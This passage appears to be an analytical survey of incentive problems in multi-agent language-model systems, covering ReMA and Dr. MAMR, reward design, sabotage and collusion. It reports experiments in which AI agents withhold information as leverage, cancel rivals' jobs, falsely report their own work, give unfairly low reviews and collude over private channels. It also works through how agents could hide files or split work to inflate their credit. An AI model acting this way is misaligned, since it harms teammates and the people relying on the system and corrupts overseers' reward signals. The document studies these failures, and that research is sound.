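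The loss of influence did not clearly reduce accuracy. The untrained team scored 75.0% on MATH500, the ReMA team 74.4% (three fewer questions out of 500), and the ReMA team with the extra instructions 75.6%. ReMA training raised the average over seven benchmarks from 50.24% to 51.97%.

A single agent trained with GRPO averaged 55.08%. If ReMA had merely turned its team into one capable agent, it should have scored about the same, so something else must explain part of the gap. Possible causes include prompting the remaining active agent to plan rather than calculate, and unstable training. The ReMA team's training reward fell to zero after about 150 steps.

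This setup has no equivalent of the workers' choice to save effort, since ReMA's objective has no private length penalty and the two roles share their weights. The reasoning agent became less influential, but the training records don't show that it received more reward for doing less work.

### Does the formula favor short exchanges?

Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues blame a normalization in ReMA's objective. ReMA averages the training signal over the T turns of a run, so that long runs don't dominate the update. Each turn's push is therefore divided by T. For two runs that start from the same exchange and earn the same reward, their theorem compares the size of the push at a given turn:

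push in short run / push in long run = (T_long / T_short) / κ

Here κ is the longer run's push divided by the shorter run's push before normalization. If κ is 1, a turn in a two-turn run receives three times the push of a turn in a six-turn run. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training favors exchanges with fewer turns, and that blank replies spread because they shorten the exchange.

They also write that when both runs have negative advantages, the shorter run "is penalized less". Their formula gives the opposite result. With an advantage of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and κ equal to 1, the pushes are:

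| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two-turn run | +1/2 | −1/2 |
| Six-turn run | +1/6 | −1/6 |

A short run receives more reinforcement than a long one when it succeeds and a larger penalty when it fails. If short and long runs each succeed half the time, the reinforcement and penalties average to zero for both, so the normalization favors neither.

When an agent chooses between two styles that each produce exchanges of a fixed length, dividing by the number of turns doesn't change which style GRPO favors, even if their success rates differ. GRPO's advantages average to zero over the group, so if one style does better than average, the other does worse, and dividing by a positive number preserves both signs. The division does change how fast the model moves toward the better style.

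A bias can appear if length also depends on whether the answer is right. Suppose an active reasoning agent is right half the time, and takes six turns when it is right and three when it is wrong. Its average push is (1/6 − 1/3)/2 = −1/12. A lazy style that is also right half the time but always takes two turns has an average push of zero, so training favors the lazy style. If wrong answers took more turns than right ones, the bias would favor the active style instead.

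Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that runs with blank or copied replies had fewer turns during the first 20 training steps. This is consistent with their explanation that the normalization favored those runs, but doesn't establish it. To test it, they would need to compare the lengths of right and wrong runs separately for lazy and active behavior.

### The changes in Dr. MAMR

Their replacement for ReMA, called Dr. MAMR, removes the division by T and adds two bonuses. The signal for each step becomes

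advantage from the final answer + 0.1 · influence score + 0.1 · restart score

The influence score compares the probability of the next message with and without the current one. To stabilize the estimate, the method groups messages with similar meanings from different runs and averages their scores. Zhang and colleagues call this "Shapley-inspired", but it averages over similar messages rather than over the possible teams that define a Shapley value.

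The printed formula doesn't match its stated purpose. It subtracts the log-probability with the message from the log-probability without it, so a message that makes the next one more likely gets a negative score. Adding that score to the advantage would discourage influence. Either the printed sign is wrong, or the method differs from the text's description.

As exchanges grow longer, the reasoning agent can also become trapped by its own earlier mistakes. Dr. MAMR lets it output a marker to discard its previous replies and start again from the instructions. When the final answer is right, the restart score is +1 if discarding the replies makes that answer more likely and −1 if it makes it less likely. When the final answer is wrong, the signs are reversed.

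The untrained model rarely restarted on its own, so Zhang and colleagues gave it supervised examples in which GPT-4o had inserted faulty reasoning followed by a restart. Dr. MAMR's results therefore reflect these extra examples as well as a different reward.

The table gives average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Model size | Untrained team | ReMA | One agent trained with GRPO | Dr. MAMR |
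|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 30.63 | 42.62 | 45.70 | 48.07 |
| 7 billion | 50.24 | 51.97 | 55.08 | 58.43 |
| 14 billion | 55.41 | 57.24 | 58.05 | 62.49 |

Dr. MAMR had the highest average at every model size. With the 7-billion-parameter model, both agents' influence grew during training, and training did not collapse, as it had under ReMA. But almost half of the 3.35-point lead over the single agent comes from four questions on the two smallest benchmarks, AIME24 and AMC23, because the average gives each benchmark equal weight.

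Zhang and colleagues then removed one change at a time from the 7-billion-parameter version and measured accuracy on four benchmarks.

| Version | AIME24 | AMC23 | Gaokao 2023 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Dr. MAMR | 20.00 | 62.50 | 65.20 | 52.34 |
| With division by T restored | 13.33 | 55.00 | 63.64 | 47.85 |
| Without the influence bonus | 13.33 | 52.50 | 63.38 | 45.31 |
| Without restarts | 16.67 | 57.50 | 63.90 | 50.58 |

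Accuracy fell on all four benchmarks after each removal. The drop on AIME24 is only one or two questions, but the losses on OlympiadBench are stronger evidence. The comparison covers accuracy but not influence, so it doesn't show which change kept the reasoning agent active.

Another experiment added scores from a model that grades reasoning steps. Training collapsed after 30 steps, which Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues attribute to reward hacking, where the agents learned to exploit the grader. The printed formula suggests a simpler cause, since it adds the grade to the ratio between a message's new and old probabilities instead of to the reward.

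That ratio starts near 1, and the training method drops a successful message from the update once the ratio passes a limit, commonly 1.2. A grade of 0.8 would immediately raise the ratio to 1.8, so successful messages would stop contributing while unsuccessful ones would still push probabilities down. If the code followed the formula, training could have collapsed without any exploitation of the grader.

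### Difference rewards and influence bonuses

Li and colleagues argue that removal credit discourages free-riding. It does solve the partnership problem, because each worker would receive the full 0.5 that its effort adds, but shared reward already provides the same incentive. A valid difference reward does not change the expected update, so it preserves any advantage that a private penalty or a faulty normalization gives to idleness during training.

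Removal credit can reveal an inert agent, since the team scores about the same without it, but finding it doesn't make it useful again. Suppose the meta-thinking agent has learned to do every calculation itself and ignore the reasoning agent's replies. No reply can then change the score, so every reply has a removal credit of zero. If the meta-thinking agent delegated a step, it would get a blank reply and the team would do worse. Neither agent can improve the result by changing alone, and a difference reward doesn't coordinate their changes.

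An influence bonus can break this deadlock because it rewards an agent for affecting its teammate even when G stays the same, but it also changes the objective. Suppose a reviewer can write a mild comment or a forceful objection, and writes each equally often. The team succeeds 80% of the time after the comment and 72% after the objection. The standard deviation of the team's score is about 0.43, so the mild comment has an advantage over the objection of 0.08 / 0.43, or about 0.19 standard deviations.

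If the objection's influence score is two standard deviations higher, Dr. MAMR's weight of 0.1, with the intended sign, adds 0.20 to the objection's advantage. Training then slightly favors the objection, even though objecting makes the team wrong more often. Under these assumptions, the bonus can outweigh a drop of up to about 8.5 percentage points in the success rate.

An agent can also gain influence by writing text that a teammate copies. Hiding the original text makes the copy much less probable, which counts as high influence. The bonus may therefore encourage one agent to take over the exchange and another to repeat it, which is the pattern Dr. MAMR was meant to prevent.

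### Payoffs that agents can act on

A language model can have an incentive to shirk when its prompt offers a payoff for keeping resources to itself. Zarov and colleagues tested checkpoints of their model in a public goods game, where agents can contribute to a common pool or keep their money. Average contributions were 49% of the available money after 50 training steps, 81% after 100 and 31% after 150, then rose to 50–53% near the end of training.

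Training on a shared reward produced neither a lasting tendency to contribute nor a steady increase in free-riding. The game imposed a private cost that the team reward did not. When agents could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout training, which suggests the model responded strongly to a change in the rules.

A low contribution can also reflect caution about teammates. In a stag hunt that Zarov and colleagues ran, at least six of eight agents had to choose the stag for the hunt to succeed, while an agent that chose the hare was guaranteed four tokens. The share of agents choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56% during training. Agents increasingly cited the safety of the hare, but explicitly self-interested reasoning did not become more common. An agent that expects too few teammates to join has a reason to choose the hare even if it would prefer the group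 to succeed.

Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, tried to remove the incentive to shirk by redesigning the payoff. Their system, MAC-SPGG, has models answer in turn, each seeing either the previous answer or all earlier ones. The last model gives the team's answer, and agent i's payoff is

Rᵢ = −ℓᵢ + (ρ/n) · C − P · [C < B] + γ · (cᵢ/B) · C

ℓᵢ is the agent's private cost, such as its token use. C is the score of the final answer, and ρ/n is the share of it that each of the n agents receives. Every agent pays a penalty P if C falls below a threshold B. The last term is a bonus that grows with both the agent's own score cᵢ and the final score. Although the formula contains private costs, the agents do not pay them out of a fixed budget, and the designer can make the rewards as large as necessary.

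Liang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the game has one equilibrium, in which every agent contributes and the team reaches the threshold. One condition is that ρ/n exceed the highest cost of improving an agent's score by one unit. If that improvement also raises the final score by one unit, the agent gains by contributing even without the bonus. For the two workers whose effort costs 0.3 and adds 0.5, the condition requires multiplying output by more than 1.2 before splitting it. Each worker then gets back more than the 0.3 its effort costs, so it no longer gains by shirking.

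The proof also assumes that every agent has a positive minimum score, on the grounds that language models don't return empty answers. This assumption makes an agent's contribution positive partly by definition. ReMA's blank replies are a counterexample to the claim about empty answers, and a nonempty reply can be just as useless as a blank one.

Liang and colleagues use the payoff to train small controllers that choose each model's generation settings. Their main team combined SmolLM2 (1.7 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Qwen3 (8 billion). They compared it with a team of three Qwen3 models, and ran both teams with and without MAC-SPGG. The table gives accuracy on grade-school mathematics.

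| Team | What each model sees | Without MAC-SPGG | With MAC-SPGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Previous answer | 79 | 93 |
| Three different models | All earlier answers | 77 | 96 |
| Three Qwen3 models | Previous answer | 77 | 94 |
| Three Qwen3 models | All earlier answers | 74 | 95 |

The gains are large, but one Qwen3 model scored 89% alone, or 92% when shown worked examples, so most of the improvement recovers accuracy that the unmodified teams had lost. Liang and colleagues did not measure whether their agents were shirking before the change, and their ablation doesn't compare controllers trained on the new payoff with the same controllers trained on a plain shared reward. Better generation settings could explain the gains without any change in shirking.

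Accuracy on the same mathematics test also depended on the order of the agents. It was between 61% and 72% when SmolLM2 answered last, and at least 90% when either larger model did. A payoff that encourages contributions doesn't enable the smallest model to improve on the answers it receives.

*Shapley-Coop* (NeurIPS 2025) has self-interested agents negotiate before and during a task, estimate one another's marginal contributions using reasoning based on the Shapley value, and redistribute the proceeds afterward. In two games and a simulated software project, this improved collaboration and produced payments that reflected the agents' contributions.

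This approach can balance the budget without recreating the partnership problem because it uses more information than total output. If each worker adds 0.5 and the team can verify who did what, the Shapley value pays each worker 0.5, which covers an effort cost of 0.3, and the payments still add up to 1. The team's estimates of who contributed replace Alchian and Demsetz's monitor, and an agent that can persuade the team to raise its estimate of that agent's contribution can earn more without contributing more.

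## Sabotage and withheld help

An agent can sabotage its teammates by actively harming their work or by withholding help. A reviewer that deletes a coder's working tests leaves the coder worse off than if it had done nothing. A reviewer withholds help if it knows why the tests fail and doesn't tell the coder, who would have done better with that information. An incompetent reviewer that has misread the tests also leaves the coder without an answer, but it isn't withholding one because it doesn't know the answer itself.

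All three cases can produce the same team reward. To tell them apart, a developer has to find out what the agent knew and could have done.

### When rank decides the prize

In *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, Lazear (1989) examined what happens when workers' pay depends on how they compare with one another. Suppose two salespeople compete for a bonus, with $1,000 for the one who sells more and $200 for the other. If one more sale raises a salesperson's chance of winning by 5 percentage points, it is worth 0.05 · $800 = $40 to them. Costing the rival one sale is also worth $40 because only the gap between them matters, even though the firm loses a sale.

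Narrowing the gap between the prizes makes sabotage less profitable, but it also weakens the reward for selling more. Lazear concluded that some narrowing is efficient among workers whose pay depends on how they compare with each other. In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, a laboratory experiment with people, a larger wage gap led, as expected, to more effort and more sabotage. Participants did less damage when the experimenters called it "sabotage".

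Despite this risk, employers have a reason to compare workers, which is that comparison removes shared luck from their pay. For example, a strong market may raise both salespeople's figures (Itoh, 1991, *Cooperation in Hierarchical Organizations*). The usual argument for relative pay assumes that neither worker can affect the other's result, but when they can, each gains if the other does badly.

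Baselines in training, such as GRPO's scoring of each attempt relative to others, are also harmless as long as the attempts run separately and can't interfere with one another.

The table shows how agent 1's reward changes when the agent affects a teammate's score, S₂, but not its own score, S₁. The team reward here is S₁ + S₂.

| Agent 1's reward | Helping raises S₂ by 10 | Harm lowers S₂ by 10 |
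|---|---|---|
| Shared: S₁ + S₂ | +10 | −10 |
| Individual: S₁ | 0 | 0 |
| Relative: S₁ − S₂ | −10 | +10 |

Agents have a reason to help their teammates under a shared reward and to harm them under a relative reward. An individual reward gives them no reason to do either, so even a small penalty for helping can stop an agent from doing it. Jha and colleagues trained agents on individual rewards with a small token penalty, and many of the agents stopped sending the numbers that their teammates needed.

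*Incentives to Help in Multi-Agent Situations* (Itoh, 1991) models workers who divide their effort between their own task and helping others. The employer does best with either a clear division of labor or substantial teamwork, not a small amount of help. To encourage help, the employer has to tie a worker's pay to a colleague's task, but this also exposes the worker to luck in that task. Itoh's working paper finds that this is worthwhile only if the correlation between the luck in the two tasks is below a certain level. Above that level, paying workers relative to each other works better, even though it discourages cooperation.

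A developer doesn't have to pay a language model for bearing risk. The equivalent problem in training is noise, which the developer can reduce by subtracting a baseline that the agent can't influence. Developers therefore have less reason than employers to accept the incentives to harm peers that come with relative pay.

### Which layouts make sabotage possible

If agents in a pool can't see one another's work, they can't damage a teammate's answer or withhold something a teammate has asked for. An agent can still draw the router away from a better answer without changing that answer. Winner-take-all rewards may encourage this.

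A chain gives agents more opportunities to sabotage each other or withhold help. An early agent can omit a fact or pass on a false one, and a later agent can discard good work. The later agent can't change what earlier agents have already written, but if the pipeline loops back to them, its criticism can lead them to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

Agents that share a workspace can do the most damage. One agent may delete another's file, cancel its job, or use up computing time that both need. It can also withhold the location of a file that a teammate is searching for.

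### An experiment in which sharing was free

In Yadav and colleagues' information-trading game, ten copies of one model played for 20 rounds. At the start, the agents held all 100 pieces of information in the game between them. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four particular pieces. A public directory listed who held every piece.

On its turn, an agent could request pieces of information, send them and submit completed tasks any number of times. Sending was free, and the sender kept its own copy. A completed task earned $10,000 for the agent that submitted it and nothing for those that had supplied the information. The prompt told every agent to cooperate and maximize the system's overall revenue.

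A simple program completed an average of 204 tasks by requesting every missing piece, sending whatever others requested and submitting tasks immediately. Agents running this program request pieces in one round and submit the tasks in the next, so ten agents with two tasks each complete about 20 tasks every two rounds, or 200 in the whole game. The average is slightly higher because, as pieces spread, agents already hold more of what they need.

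Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time to separate unwillingness from incompetence. In one version, the system requested every missing piece, and the agents decided whether to send it. In another, the agents made the requests, and the system answered truthfully. The table gives the tasks completed as a percentage of the program's total.

| Model | Normal game | Requests automated | Sending automated |
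|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

The copies of o3 requested information and submitted tasks almost perfectly when the system did the sending. When they had to send the information themselves, they completed few tasks, even though the system made every request for them. The copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, shared well enough to reach 86% when the system made the requests, but did poorly when they had to make their own.

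The results for o3-mini are harder to interpret. Automating its requests cut its score from 50% to 17%, although willing agents should benefit from having less to do. In the normal game, it had answered about 95% of requests. Yadav and colleagues attribute the low score to withholding, but the automatic requests may also have confused the agents or distracted them from their tasks.

The researchers then tried three remedies. One added explicit rules to the prompt, telling agents to request what they need, send what others request, and submit tasks as soon as possible. Another paid the sender $1,000 for each truthful piece of information, a tenth of a task's value. The third hid from each agent the other agents' revenues, public system messages, and the record of its own earlier thoughts. The table gives the average number of tasks completed.

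| Model | No remedy | Explicit rules | Sharing bonus | Hidden information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 | 64 |
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |

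The bonus nearly tripled o3's output. The game ignored duplicates, so agents couldn't collect the bonus repeatedly by resending the same piece. A developer who adds such a bonus to a real system would need a similar check.

Yadav and colleagues conclude that explicit rules help models that lack competence, while a bonus helps those that don't cooperate. GPT-5-mini does not fit this division well. It reached 95% when the system did the sending, which suggests its problem was sharing, yet the rules helped it more than the bonus did. This is less surprising because one of the rules told agents to send what others requested.

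Hiding information helped several models, perhaps because they no longer compared their revenue with others'. But this changed three things at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

### Is withholding sabotage?

Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of the agents' private thoughts, written before they acted, for language about withholding information, using it as leverage or putting their own tasks first. They found such language in 39.3% of o3's thoughts, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's, 0.1% of o3-mini's, and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One copy of o3 described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip".

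These thoughts suggest that copies of o3 often withheld information deliberately, so "sabotage" fairly describes the effect on their teammates, though they don't suggest that o3 wanted the others to fail. Its copies treated the game as a market where they might get something in return for their information. This was a poor strategy in a game where sharing was free, and it went against the instruction to maximize everyone's revenue.

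There is much less reason to call o3-mini's behavior sabotage, because its written reasoning contained almost no language of refusal. A word search can miss refusals phrased in other ways, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determined its action. Still, a low score alone isn't enough to distinguish sabotage from an inability to play the game well.

All eight models date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would behave. The result for o3 did not depend on the exact size of the game. With 20 agents, it completed 18% as many tasks as the program, and with 30 rounds, it completed 25% as many.

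### Competitive and cooperative goals

Several experiments have changed the goal in the agents' prompts without training the agents on it.

Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, compared individual and relative rewards. Two copies of a model shared a system for preparing software releases. Each was responsible for one release, but the system also allowed it to cancel the other's jobs. Agent i's reward was

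Rᵢ = (1 − λ) · Sᵢ + λ · (50 + (Sᵢ − Sⱼ)/2)

where Sᵢ is its own score and Sⱼ is its rival's, both out of 100. Setting λ to 0 gives an individual reward, and setting it to 1 gives a relative one. Suppose one agent is going to score 0 and its rival 100. With a relative reward, the losing agent receives 50 − 50 = 0. If it ruins the rival's release, both score 0, and it receives 50. With an individual reward, it receives 0 either way.

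Kanchi also varied whether the prompt listed interference among the available actions and whether it stated the consequences. Each condition had 52 runs. The table shows how many runs had interference when the prompt listed it.

| Reward | Consequences | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Not stated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Individual | Stated | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Relative | Not stated | 6 | 20 | 3 |
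| Relative | Stated | 18 | 52 | 48 |

The relative reward greatly increased interference when the prompt also stated the consequences. But when the prompt didn't list interference as an option, no agent interfered under either reward, even though the tool to do so was still available. When agents interfered, they mentioned the reward formula or their relative standing in their reasoning 88% of the time.

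The agent that started behind did not complete its own release in any of the 1,247 runs, so harming its rival was the only way it found to improve its relative reward. Agents with a realistic chance of succeeding honestly might interfere less.

The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never interfered in a combined 100 runs. Some of those runs gave them little temptation, but 20 used a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 each interfered in 9 runs out of 10. The newer models mostly objected that interference would be harmful or unfair. The evidence is weaker for Opus 5.5 because it may have recognized that it was being tested. Kanchi also found that blocking agents from acting on a teammate's resources stopped direct interference, but didn't stop them from causing harm by falsely reporting their own work.

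When only two agents compete, each gets the whole benefit of the other's loss, but in a larger group most of that benefit goes to someone else. *When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a simulated conference where agents submit papers and review their rivals' work. If a reviewer's unfairly low score gets a paper rejected, any of the other rejected papers may take its place. A reviewer who submitted 2 of 40 equally likely replacements therefore gains only 0.05 of an acceptance on average.

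Language models playing as reviewers nevertheless gave unfairly low scores, even outside colluding groups. There, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so at 12% of opportunities under one submission rule and 20% under another, and Qwen3.7-Flash did so at 13% and 11%. Reviewers inside colluding groups did so far more often.

*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) compared how five small models behaved when prompted to maximize their own energy and when prompted to maximize the group's total. The models spent energy on every token they wrote and earned it back by answering questions. A model that ran out of energy stopped playing until another model donated some.

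No model donated under the individual goal. Under the team goal, one of the smaller models used 29% of its actions to donate, and the two largest models received 59 donations over five runs. Three models gained more energy than they used under the individual goal, but none did under the team goal, partly because so much energy went to the least efficient models.

A separate version let agents spend 10 energy to make a job worthless to everyone. Only one model did this, four times in total, and only under the individual goal. Hansen and colleagues call that goal competitive, but it rewarded agents for their own energy, not for having more than others. Sabotage used up energy and a turn and earned nothing directly, so its rarity doesn't show how these models would act under a relative reward.

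*The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that a competitive prompt can also change how models talk to one another. Four models discussed questions either normally or after reading that only one could win and the loser would be removed from the platform. Another model rated their answers for exaggeration, inflammatory language, personal attacks and flattery. On persuasive essays, the average rating rose from 0.27 to 1.18 with the competitive prompt, while a measure of factual accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.26. On questions with a definite answer, accuracy fell only from 24% to 20%.

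Harsh criticism can still help a teammate find an error, so hostile language is not necessarily sabotage. The prompt combined competition with a threat of removal, so the results don't separate their effects. They do show that competition can lower the quality of the team's work even when no agent can delete or block anything.

### When an agent can influence its comparison

A difference reward can create a similar incentive for harm, even though it starts from the team's score. In a hypothetical example, a team scores 0.9 with a certain agent and would score 0.8 without it, so the agent's removal credit is 0.1. If the agent hides a file that the others need and uses it to help the team, the team still scores 0.9, but the others would score only 0.3 alone. The agent's credit rises to 0.6, although it has contributed nothing more.

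The credit can rise even if hiding the file hurts the team. The bottom row of the table shows a hypothetical case in which hiding the file lowers the team's score to 0.7.

| What the agent does | Team's score | Others' score after its action | Credit | Credit with the comparison fixed at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the file in place | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Hides it without affecting the team's score | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
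| Hides it and slows the team down | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 |

Training on the manipulated credit would favor hiding the file in both cases, even if the agent first did so by accident.

*Equal Pay for Unequal Work* describes how human team members may sabotage one another to persuade the owner to adopt a pay scheme that suits them better. The owner can remove that incentive by committing to pay everyone the same. Similarly, a shared reward gives the agent in the example no reason to hide the file.

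A developer who wants to keep the difference reward can save a copy of the workspace before the agent's first action, then run the other agents from that copy to get the comparison score. The copy still contains the file, so the comparison score stays at 0.8 whatever the agent does. CCPO needs the same safeguard, as Li and colleagues note.

If an agent acts several times and the developer saves a new copy before each turn, a file the agent hides on turn 1 will be missing from the copy for turn 2, which inflates the credit for turn 2. This does no harm if that credit trains only what the agent wrote on turn 2. But if the developer adds up the credits and trains every turn on the total, the agent is again rewarded for hiding the file.

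Damage that lasts beyond a single run can cause the same problem. Suppose agents share notes across tasks, and one agent deletes a useful page. The next task starts from a saved copy that already lacks the page, so the other agents look less capable when they work without that agent. The developer can prevent this by restoring the notes to the same state before every training run.

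## Collusion within a team

In collusion within a team, some members raise each other's credit at the expense of the joint objective, through a joint change that none of them would gain from making alone. This differs from a single agent hiding a file to inflate its own credit, and from a whole team coordinating against its grader, which raises every agent's reward.

### Who gains and who loses

Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, define collusion by its results. As Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, restate the definition, it compares the agents' behavior π′ with a baseline π. The behavior is weakly collusive if there are at least two colluders and at least one victim, and

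Uⱼ(π′) > Uⱼ(π) for every colluder j

Uᵢ(π′) < Uᵢ(π) for every victim i

Here U is an agent's expected total reward. Strong collusion also requires π and π′ to be Nash equilibria, meaning that no agent could gain by changing only its own behavior.

Neither version requires intent or secrecy, so both can include agents that fall into a harmful pattern by accident. The forum post *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* objects that any party that loses can claim to be a victim of collusion. If a monitor catches an agent hacking a data center and alerts a person, the agent has lost to two parties that worked together. Few people would call that collusion, because the monitor was doing its job. Within a team, the designer's objective settles such cases, because coordination that serves the objective is cooperation even if one member earns less.

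Under a shared reward, every agent has the same expected reward, J, so a subgroup cannot raise its own reward while lowering its teammates'. Collusion within a team therefore requires individual stakes, such as separate scores or bonuses, or a hidden aim that some agents pursue instead of the reward.

Peer ratings like SEPO's can create individual stakes, because one agent's share of the credit can rise only if another's falls. In a team of three, two agents could both gain by rating each other highly and the third poorly.

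Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, represent a hidden aim as a weighted mix of two objectives:

F_λ = (1 − λ) · F_n + λ · F_c

Suppose colluding agents maximize (1 − λ)F_n + λF_c, where F_n is the objective the designer intended, F_c is the colluders' own objective, and λ is the weight they give it. If a joint move lowers F_n by 2 and raises F_c by 3, they would make it when λ is above 0.4. Training on a shared reward gives agents no reason to acquire an objective like F_c, but a model could have one from earlier training or get one from its prompt.

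### Credit that rewards a joint move

Difference rewards also create individual stakes. An agent's removal credit is 0 if it is redundant and 1 if it is indispensable. Two coders who could each write the whole program can therefore raise both their credits from 0 to 1 by writing one half each, even though the team delivers a working program either way.

So far the coders gain and nobody loses. But redundancy usually has some value, because if one agent's work fails, another's can replace it. Suppose each coder's part fails 10% of the time, independently of the other's.

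| What the coders write | Team's expected score | Coder 1's credit | Coder 2's credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both write the whole program | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Coder 1 writes half, coder 2 the whole | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Coder 1 writes the whole, coder 2 half | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Each writes a different half | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Splitting the program raises each coder's credit from 0.09 to 0.81 but lowers the team's score from 0.99 to 0.81. Neither coder would write only a part on its own, because each gets more credit by writing the whole program whatever the other does. Coder 1 gets 0.09 instead of 0 if coder 2 writes the whole program, and 0.90 instead of 0.81 if coder 2 writes only a part. The credit puts the coders in a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating with each other makes the program less reliable.

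The reason is visible in the sum of their credits:

D₁ + D₂ = 2G − B₁ − B₂

B₁ is what the team would score without coder 1, so it depends only on coder 2. Coder 1 can't lower B₁, but it can help coder 2 by becoming less able to finish the job alone, which lowers B₂. Coder 2 can help coder 1 in the same way.

Groves mechanisms in economics have the same weakness. In the best known, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, people report how much they value each option. The mechanism picks the option with the highest total and charges each person for the loss that their report causes the others. An honest person's payoff is then the group's total value minus a term that the person can't influence, which is the structure of a difference reward. Telling the truth is the best choice for each individual, but a coalition may gain by misreporting together.

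Suppose a town is deciding whether to build a road that would be worth $10 to each of two residents and cost each of three others $10. Honest reports add up to −$10, so the town doesn't build it. If one supporter claims a value of $40, the total becomes +$20 and the town builds the road. That supporter then has to pay $20, the net loss to the other four, for a road worth $10. But if both supporters claim $40, the total is still +$10 without either one's claim, so neither pays anything. Each supporter gains $10, and the three opponents lose $30 in total.

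*Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025) notes that VCG is vulnerable to collusion unless its outcome is in the core, meaning no group of participants could do better by dealing only with one another. It adds that an auction can be both truthful and collusion-proof only if it offers each bidder a fixed price to take or leave.

The equivalent for a team is a comparison score that no agent can influence, such as one measured in advance with frozen copies of the agents. Each agent's reward is then G minus a constant, so no coalition can gain by lowering G. But a fixed score can't adjust for what parallel teammates wrote in each run, so credit protected against collusion in this way loses much of its noise advantage over shared reward.

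Under Shapley values, the coders would lose by their arrangement because the values always add up to the team's score. Each coder's value would be 0.495 if both wrote the whole program and 0.405 if they split it. But a subgroup can gain at a teammate's expense. If three agents can each finish a task alone, each has a Shapley value of ⅓. If two of them block the third's access to files it needs, so that it can't finish the task without them, their values rise to ½ each and the third agent's falls to 0, while the team's score stays at 1.

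### What training does with these credits

Ordinary gradient training does not push the coders toward splitting the program. A valid difference reward has the same expected update as a shared reward, so it moves each coder toward whatever raises the team's score while the other coder's behavior stays fixed. In the example, that means writing the whole program. If the coders never failed, each coder's credit would depend only on what the other did, so the credits would not push them in either direction, though they could still drift into splitting the work.

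Giving both coders the same weights doesn't change this, as long as the update scales each text's contribution by its own author's credit. But if a developer trained both coders on the sum of their credits, training would favor the split, because the sum would rise from 0.18 to 0.90 when one coder switched to half the program, and to 1.62 when the other followed. A developer who trained several teams and kept the one with the highest average credit would also select for the split.

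Repeated tasks can have a similar effect if, as in the hidden-file case, the developer trains every message on its author's total credit for the run. If one coder writes half a program on the first of ten tasks, and this leads the other coder to do the same on later tasks, the first coder's total can rise.

Agents that know the payment rule and pursue the payoff don't need training to discover how to collude. They could reason their way to an agreement and, if they expect to meet again, stop cooperating with a partner that breaks it. Experiments have tested simpler situations, in which some agents receive a private channel or an instruction to favor one another.

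### A private channel in a cooperative team

Nakamura and colleagues built Colosseum to measure collusion in tasks where a program can calculate how well the agents could have done. In one task, agents representing software engineers each choose a ticket. The joint score rises with the number and priority of the tickets they take. It falls with each agent's cost and when two agents take the same ticket. In the other tasks, agents schedule meetings or move patients and supplies through hospitals.

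The program also credits each agent with a part of the joint score. An agent's regret is the extra reward it could have received by choosing differently while the others kept their choices. From this, the researchers calculate

coalition advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the coalition

If two coalition members have an average regret of 1 and the other four average 3, the coalition advantage is 2. A positive value means the coalition ended up with better choices than the others, but it doesn't show that its members planned this or that the team's score fell.

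The main experiment covered 19 models. In the control condition, all agents talked on one public channel. In the unprompted condition, two randomly chosen agents also had a private channel, with no suggestion that they should collude. In the prompted condition, those two had instructions to maximize their combined reward. GPT-5.4 rated the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5.

| Change from the control | Unprompted | Prompted |
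|---|---|---|
| Models with a higher coalition advantage | 11 of 19 (57.89%) | 15 of 19 (78.95%) |
| Models whose collusion rating rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 (10.53%) | 15 of 19 (78.95%) |

The unprompted result for coalition advantage is close to chance. If the private channel had no effect and each model were equally likely to move up or down, 11 or more models would move up about a third of the time, and 15 or more would do so about 1% of the time.

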